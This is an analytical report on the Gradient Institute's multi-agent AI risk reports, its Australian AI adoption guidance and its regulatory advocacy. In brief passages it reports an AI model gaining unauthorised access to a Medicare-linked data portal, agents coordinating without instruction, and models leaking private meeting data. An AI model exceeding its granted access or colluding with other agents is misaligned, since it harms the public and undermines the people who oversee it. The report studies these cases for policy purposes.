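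An organisation can also misjudge which tier it is in. If a help desk built for human customers starts receiving messages from customers' own agents, the organisation no longer controls every agent in the system.

### What changed between the reports

The 2025 report treated monoculture and conformity bias as failures. The 2026 report treats them as risk factors that can lead to "false consensus", a failure in which agents agree on a wrong answer and reinforce it. Mixed motives also became a risk factor, and poor theory of mind became part of the explanation for failed communication.

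The new arrangement is an improvement because running every agent on one model isn't itself a failure, and an organisation can check for it before anything goes wrong. The arrangement also separates two remedies. Using different models reduces the errors that agents share from the start, while hiding their answers from each other until all have voted reduces the pressure to conform.

The evidence suggests that using different models will help less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. The 2026 report cites Kim and colleagues, who evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If every question had four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. In AI Village, the invented list also spread among agents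 from different companies.

Cemri and colleagues found that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems was miscoordination between agents. This figure supports the emphasis on handoffs, but it doesn't measure how often the systems fail.

It is also hard to know how many organisations have these problems yet. For the 2026 report, the authors consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organisations had several agents but rarely coordinated them deliberately. The main exception was coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a task. Customer-facing systems might pass a query from one agent to another, but often only one was active at a time. The authors thank ten people for these consultations, including Chris Dolman, a fellow of the institute, so the sample is small and not fully independent of the institute.

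Much of the report therefore prepares for systems that few of these organisations had built. It argues that shared identity systems and emergency brakes are cheaper to build now, before many agents depend on the alternatives. Agents can also interact without anyone planning it, for instance when two employees' assistants edit the same calendar. The institute has since pointed to cases inside leading AI labs where agents meant to work alone began working together without explicit instruction.

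### Do the warnings hold up?

The reports rest mainly on experiments by other researchers. The 2026 report cites Barrak, who studied a chain of agents in which one planned a task, one carried it out and one criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The invented factory case follows the same pattern. Barrak's result suggests that a critic at the end of the chain is a weak safeguard.

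According to the 2026 report, which draws on Zhu and colleagues, three changes to what agents read before they answer can reduce conformity: adding a peer that dissents, condensing the discussion so that the majority's answer carries less weight, and asking each agent to reconsider its position. The report does not give the size of the reduction.

Both reports cite GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which agents share a limited resource, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents usually used up the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. This fits the institute's warnings about mixed motives, but the 2025 report cautions that agents may behave differently outside such simplified games. Giving everyone a single shared agent would remove the competition but create a privacy risk. The 2026 report cites Mireshghallah and colleagues, who found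 that models summarising meetings between several people leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even when explicitly instructed to protect it.

These studies test the institute's claims about agents but not its frameworks. Neither of the institute's reports includes a trial of whether its framework helps people predict failures. In such a trial, two teams could assess the same system, one with the framework and one without, to see which predicts more of the failures that later occur. In 2025 the authors said that their failure modes and methods were not yet mature. Until someone runs such a trial, the frameworks are best used as checklists. An organisation that works through one may notice a risk it had missed, but it can't conclude from that that its system is safe.

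The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary for the public, calls the framework a "world-first". It describes "entirely new types of failure", but also says that none of the failure modes in the report is entirely new and that they differ in speed, scale and how few chances people have to intervene. The second description fits most of the cases better, since businesses colluded on prices and misread each other's messages long before they used AI agents.

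The advice to businesses is much simpler than the framework. In *When AI agents interact*, a post for the National AI Centre, Solomon (2026) tells organisations to evaluate their agents together, agree on rules with other organisations before their agents interact, and assume that an agent dealing with unfamiliar parties might be attacked. A small business could follow most of this without knowing the framework's tiers. Solomon also promised further guidance on agents.

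### Other safety research

The institute's earlier safety research was on a smaller scale. The donation from Cadent in 2023 paid for a doctoral student to spend three months studying how people might use language models to manipulate others for commercial, political or criminal purposes, and what technical defences might work. The institute promised a paper by mid-2024. Liam Carroll, a co-author of both agent reports, holds a research post funded jointly by the institute and Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation. According to the institute, he is building tools to help establish whether AI systems are safe, using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. The institute also contributed expertise to an international exercise on testing agents, described in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic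 evaluations across domains* (2025). The department consulted researchers from five Australian groups, including Gradient. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants wanted to improve the tests, not to rank models, and they looked at the steps an agent took as well as its final answer.

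## What has it advised governments to do, and what came of it?

Australian businesses are most likely to meet the institute's advice under the government's name. In July 2025 the National AI Centre engaged the institute to help write basic guidance on using AI safely, suitable for any organisation in the country. The result, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), came out that October. It has six practices:

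1. Decide who is accountable. A senior leader oversees all use of AI, and each system later gets its own responsible person.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly. The organisation works out whom its systems may affect and gives those people a way to challenge a decision.
3. Measure and manage risks. It screens each use of AI, sets controls to match the risk and investigates incidents.
4. Share essential information. It keeps a list of its AI systems and tells people when AI is dealing with them or influencing decisions about them.
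5. Test and monitor. It asks suppliers for proof of testing, runs its own tests before launch and watches for changes afterwards.
6. Maintain human control. Someone can pause, override or shut down each system, and critical work can continue without it.

Three templates help with the first steps. The policy template is a draft document that tells staff how the organisation will use AI and manage the risks. The organisation can record every AI system and its uses in the register template, including AI inside products bought for other reasons, such as recruitment software. The screening tool is a set of questions for deciding which uses need closer attention.

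Gradient Institute's *New Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) says that the institute and the Centre together developed the six practices, the three templates and *Foundations*, the short document that explains the practices. The Centre wrote the longer companion, *Implementation practices*, and the institute was one of three outside contributors, with Data61 and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. *Foundations* doesn't name its outside authors, so this division of credit is the institute's own account.

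The guidance is the first update to the 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the institute also had input into. The update condensed the standard's ten "guardrails" into six practices and extended the advice beyond organisations that use AI to those that develop it.

### A restaurant's chatbot

Suppose a restaurant wants a chatbot, built on a large language model, to take bookings. The owner works through the seven yes-or-no questions in the National AI Centre's *AI screening tool* (2025).

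| Does the system ... | Likely answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| handle personal or confidential information? | Yes | It takes names and phone numbers |
| talk to users freely without meaningful human oversight? | Yes | It writes its own replies |
| act autonomously at scale, or resist intervention? | No | The owner can switch it off |
| affect decisions about vulnerable or marginalised people? | No | It only allocates tables |
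| work in a regulated area or have legal effects? | No | A booking has little legal weight |
| risk harm that is hard to contest or reverse? | No | Staff can fix a lost booking |
| serve many purposes or adapt easily to new ones? | Yes | It runs on a general-purpose model |

If any answer is yes, the use may need more oversight, and the tool recommends consulting senior leaders or a governance committee before detailed planning. In a small restaurant, the senior leader is the owner, who is also the person filling in the form.

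The tool's introduction gives a restaurant's booking chatbot as an example of a use that needs less attention than a system that decides complaints and refunds, yet both would get at least one yes. The last question alone would get a yes for almost anything built on a large language model, which makes it hard for the tool to serve its purpose of stopping minor uses from overloading an organisation's approval process.

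Still, that last yes is justified. A diner could ask the same chatbot whether a dish contains peanuts, and a wrong answer could kill someone. An owner who thinks about why the answer is yes might restrict the chatbot to bookings and send every other question to staff. So the tool works better as a prompt for thought than as a filter. A later version, *AI screening questions*, moves in this direction by telling users there are "no scores or automatic outcomes". It is on AI.gov.au, which the Centre launched to give smaller organisations one place to find such advice, as Digital Watch's *Australia launches national AI platform ‘AI.gov.au’* describes.

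### Who uses the guidance?

Most of the evidence comes from the Gradient Institute's impact report for 2025, which lists three official adopters of its guidance. The government's business website uses it as its advice on AI, the Future Skills Organisation built it into national AI training, and TAFE, the public system of vocational colleges, has also adopted it. All three can reach small businesses, though the institute also sits on a technical committee for the Future Skills Organisation's AI project. The institute says "many organisations" have taken up the practices directly, but doesn't name any. It also counts more than 27,000 "interactions" with AI guidance materials without defining an interaction, which could be anything from a page view to a completed template.

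None of this shows whether businesses behave differently. The 2025 Responsible AI Index, which the law firm Maddocks cites, provides a baseline from before the guidance. In it, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put responsible practices in place. If the 29% figure rises in later surveys, the guidance may be part of the reason, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of three years of news about AI failures.

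The institute also claims to have shaped 80% of the Australian Government's AI guides for industry. According to a footnote, the figure covers guides that DISR published from 2019 to 2025 and counts those "co-written or influenced" by the institute. Co-writing *Foundations* therefore counts the same as commenting on someone else's draft. The footnote doesn't list the guides or give their number, and the percentage could change considerably depending on what counts as one guide. If DISR had published five other guides and the institute had influenced three of them, counting the October 2025 package as one guide would give the institute four out of six, or 67%. Counting the package's two documents and three templates separately would give it eight out of ten, or 80%. The figure is believable as a measure of how often DISR consults the institute, but readers can learn little from it about how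 much of the advice is the institute's.

### New South Wales and international standards

The institute has a seat on the New South Wales Government's AI Review Committee and has worked with the state's Office of AI to help agencies use AI more safely. The impact report mentions both roles but doesn't describe any project the committee reviewed or any recommendation the institute made, so it gives no basis for judging their effect. State officials also reviewed a draft of the institute's 2025 report on AI agents.

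Institute staff joined two working groups for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, one on assessing risks and one on technical ways to reduce them. They also contribute to international AI standards through ISO/IEC and to Australian committees on AI standards. The institute presents this work as a counterweight to industry, which has far more people taking part. It doesn't identify any passage that its staff changed.

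### The case for regulating frontier models

The institute has sent policy submissions to government since its first year, when it commented on a proposed national framework for AI ethics. It made its most detailed argument in July 2023, when DISR was consulting on how to regulate AI. In its discussion paper, the department suggested sorting AI systems into risk tiers, each with a preset list of controls.

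*Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, the institute's reply (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), argued that assigning each system to a risk tier would not work because a system's risk varies by type of harm. A system may be likely to discriminate but unlikely to spread misinformation, so the controls for its tier could fail to prevent discrimination while adding needless expense to guard against misinformation. Developers might also escape the rules by redesigning a product to fall outside the legal definition of AI.

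The submission divided risks by where they arise. Some come from using AI for a particular purpose, such as a fraud detector that blocks honest customers' cards. For these, it recommended applying the law that already governs the purpose, along with privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law, and updating them where AI creates a gap. Other risks arise while a company is developing a model, before anyone has chosen a purpose. McCalman and colleagues thought this was true of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and wanted new law for them. They reasoned as follows:

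1. Developers make models more capable largely by training them with more computing power.
2. Nobody can predict which abilities will appear, and some may be dangerous, such as helping someone to make a pathogen.
3. Testers can't try every prompt, so a dangerous ability may escape notice.
4. Once the model is in wide use, somebody may trigger that ability.
5. The way to prevent this is to keep the ability out of the model, which is only possible during development.

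They concluded that developers should have to show that a model poses no danger to public safety before releasing it, and compared this with the rules for medicines and genetically modified organisms.

The third step undermines the conclusion. If testing can't rule out a hidden ability, no developer could ever show that a model poses no danger, and the rule would ban all frontier models, which the submission opposes. To avoid this, it proposes safety standards that separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Medicines regulators make a similar judgement when they approve a drug despite its side effects. But they can weigh the side effects against the benefit to patients with a particular illness, and a general-purpose model has no single use to weigh its risks against.

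The submission recommended that the government fund safety standards and ways of checking compliance, and lead an international effort, perhaps by sponsoring a UN General Assembly resolution. It also recommended national rules with enforcement, and a government body with enough technical expertise to help existing regulators, advise ministers and possibly regulate frontier models itself.

The Australian Government's modest first response, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, included an expert advisory body to help develop options for further guardrails. Simpson-Young joined the temporary group, and DISR consulted it on a proposals paper in September 2024. According to Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024), the paper defined "high risk AI" and proposed ten mandatory guardrails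 for it. Despite Simpson-Young's place in the group, the proposal looks much like the approach the institute had criticised a year earlier, with one list of controls for every system above a threshold, although the options for enforcing the guardrails did build on existing law.

### The Bletchley summit

In October 2023, days before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the institute's two leaders published advice for attendees in *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* (Caetano and Simpson-Young, 2023). They called for an international agreement that included both the United States and China. They proposed a working group to draft plans for a small international body, which would set minimum safety standards for frontier AI and certify that each country's rules met them. They accepted that AI companies had to be involved, since the companies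 know their models best, but worried that the companies would steer the talks to protect their market position and avoid liability. They therefore wanted the working group to include independent experts and advocates of open-source AI, and wanted liability to be high on the agenda.

They thought Australia could broker such a deal. It had scientific expertise but little commercial stake in frontier AI, and its diplomats had brokered agreements in 2013 and 2021 on how international law applies in cyberspace.

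Parts of the paper make claims that are stronger than the evidence for them. The July submission had described language models as capable of "facilitating" the synthesis of pandemic agents. Three months later, Caetano and Simpson-Young wrote that existing models were "proven" to be capable of helping non-experts cause a pandemic, and referred readers to the July submission for scientific references. Nobody had shown that a model could enable a non-expert to cause a pandemic, which takes far more than useful information.

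Two Australian ministers, Richard Marles and Ed Husic, attended the summit, and Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration there, according to FST's *Australia signs declaration at AI Safety Summit*. Australia and other countries also backed cooperation between governments and AI companies on safety testing, in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The summit did not create the certifying body that the institute wanted.

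### Is existing law enough?

When DISR consulted on its mandatory guardrails in 2024, some respondents wanted to go much further than the institute had. Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) called for a new Australian AI Act and an AI Commissioner to regulate the whole economy under it. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) argued that neither the country's laws nor its systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose. Their co-author José-Miguel Bello y Villarino had contributed to the institute's 2023 submission.

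The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, took the opposite position in its 2025 interim report on data and digital technology. It wanted the government to build on existing law and to treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. Its argument is strong for most uses of AI, because discrimination is unlawful whether a manager or a model makes the decision, and AI-specific rules can duplicate or contradict existing law.

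The institute had made much the same argument about applications in 2023, so its reply, *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), disputes only part of the Commission's position. The institute accepts that the approach can work for traditional technologies, including some forms of AI. It argues that advanced AI is different because nobody knows how its abilities will develop, it can serve almost any purpose, and scientists understand poorly how it works. Waiting for a gap in the law to become visible is reasonable if the first failure is likely to be small, but the institute worries that the first failure of advanced AI might be large.

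An incident in June 2026 is a fair test of the two positions. An OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and OpenAI told the government only months later. No Australian organisation had chosen to use the model for this, so rules aimed at particular applications hardly applied. Existing law had also not ensured that the government was warned promptly. But the effect on government systems was minor, according to Marles, and ministers were able to respond afterwards, which is how the Commission's approach is supposed to work.

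### Who brought about the Australian AI Safety Institute?

The Gradient Institute counts the Australian AI Safety Institute among its successes. Between July 2023 and the new body's announcement in November 2025, it made four formal submissions to DISR, Treasury and the Productivity Commission, wrote a paper with the policy group Good Ancestors and took part in a joint presentation to DISR in Canberra. In its impact report, the Gradient Institute describes the new body's scope as "closely aligned" with its own proposals and acknowledges that many others contributed.

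In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission recommended an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office to promote safety and protect human rights. It repeated the recommendation in April 2023, three months before the institute's campaign began. The Commission's *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023) argued that countries should first adapt their existing laws and regulators, but would eventually need a dedicated body for new risks. The two organisations knew each other's views. Caetano and Kimberlee Weatherall, a fellow of the institute, had made a submission to the Commission's inquiry in 2020, the year the institute wrote its technical paper on algorithmic bias.

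In the 2023 consultation, a group called GAP, apparently Good Ancestors under an earlier name, also urged the government to acknowledge catastrophic risks from AI, as GAP's *Safe and Responsible AI* records.

Events abroad may have influenced Australia's decision to create a safety institute more than any submission did. The UK set up its own institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and an international network of institutes followed. DISR was taking part in the network's testing exercises in 2025, before Australia's institute opened. Taking part gave the government an obvious reason to create its own institute.

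It is fair to say that the institute "helped make the case", since it argued for a national body early, repeatedly and in public. But there is no good evidence that the government would have decided otherwise without it. "Closely aligned" also overstates the match in scope. In 2023 the institute imagined a body that might both advise on frontier models and enforce rules for them. A year after announcing the Australian AI Safety Institute, the government decided to give enforcement to a separate regulator.

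### A regulator after the Medicare breach

In November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised legislation for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. This decision came closest to what the institute had asked for three years earlier. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that they would also have to publish their safety frameworks, and that the regulator would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

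The plan follows the main idea of the 2023 submission, that frontier models need rules of their own that apply during development. But the government gave the Medicare breach as its reason. It had commissioned a review in September, after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and it accepted all 18 recommendations. Marles called the unauthorised access and the delay in reporting it "completely unacceptable". The breach explains the plan's timing much better than the institute's advice does, although the institute and others may have already made the idea familiar to officials, which could be why a detailed plan was ready within two months.

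Several of the institute's requests have still not been met. None of the duties announced so far would make a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The penalties are for breaking the regulator's rules, whereas Caetano and Simpson-Young wanted developers to be liable for the harm their models cause. The standards are also national, and the institute warned in 2023 that national rules alone could not manage the risk, because a cyberattack or a pandemic that starts with a model in one country can reach any other. The Medicare breach, by an American company's model, is a small example.
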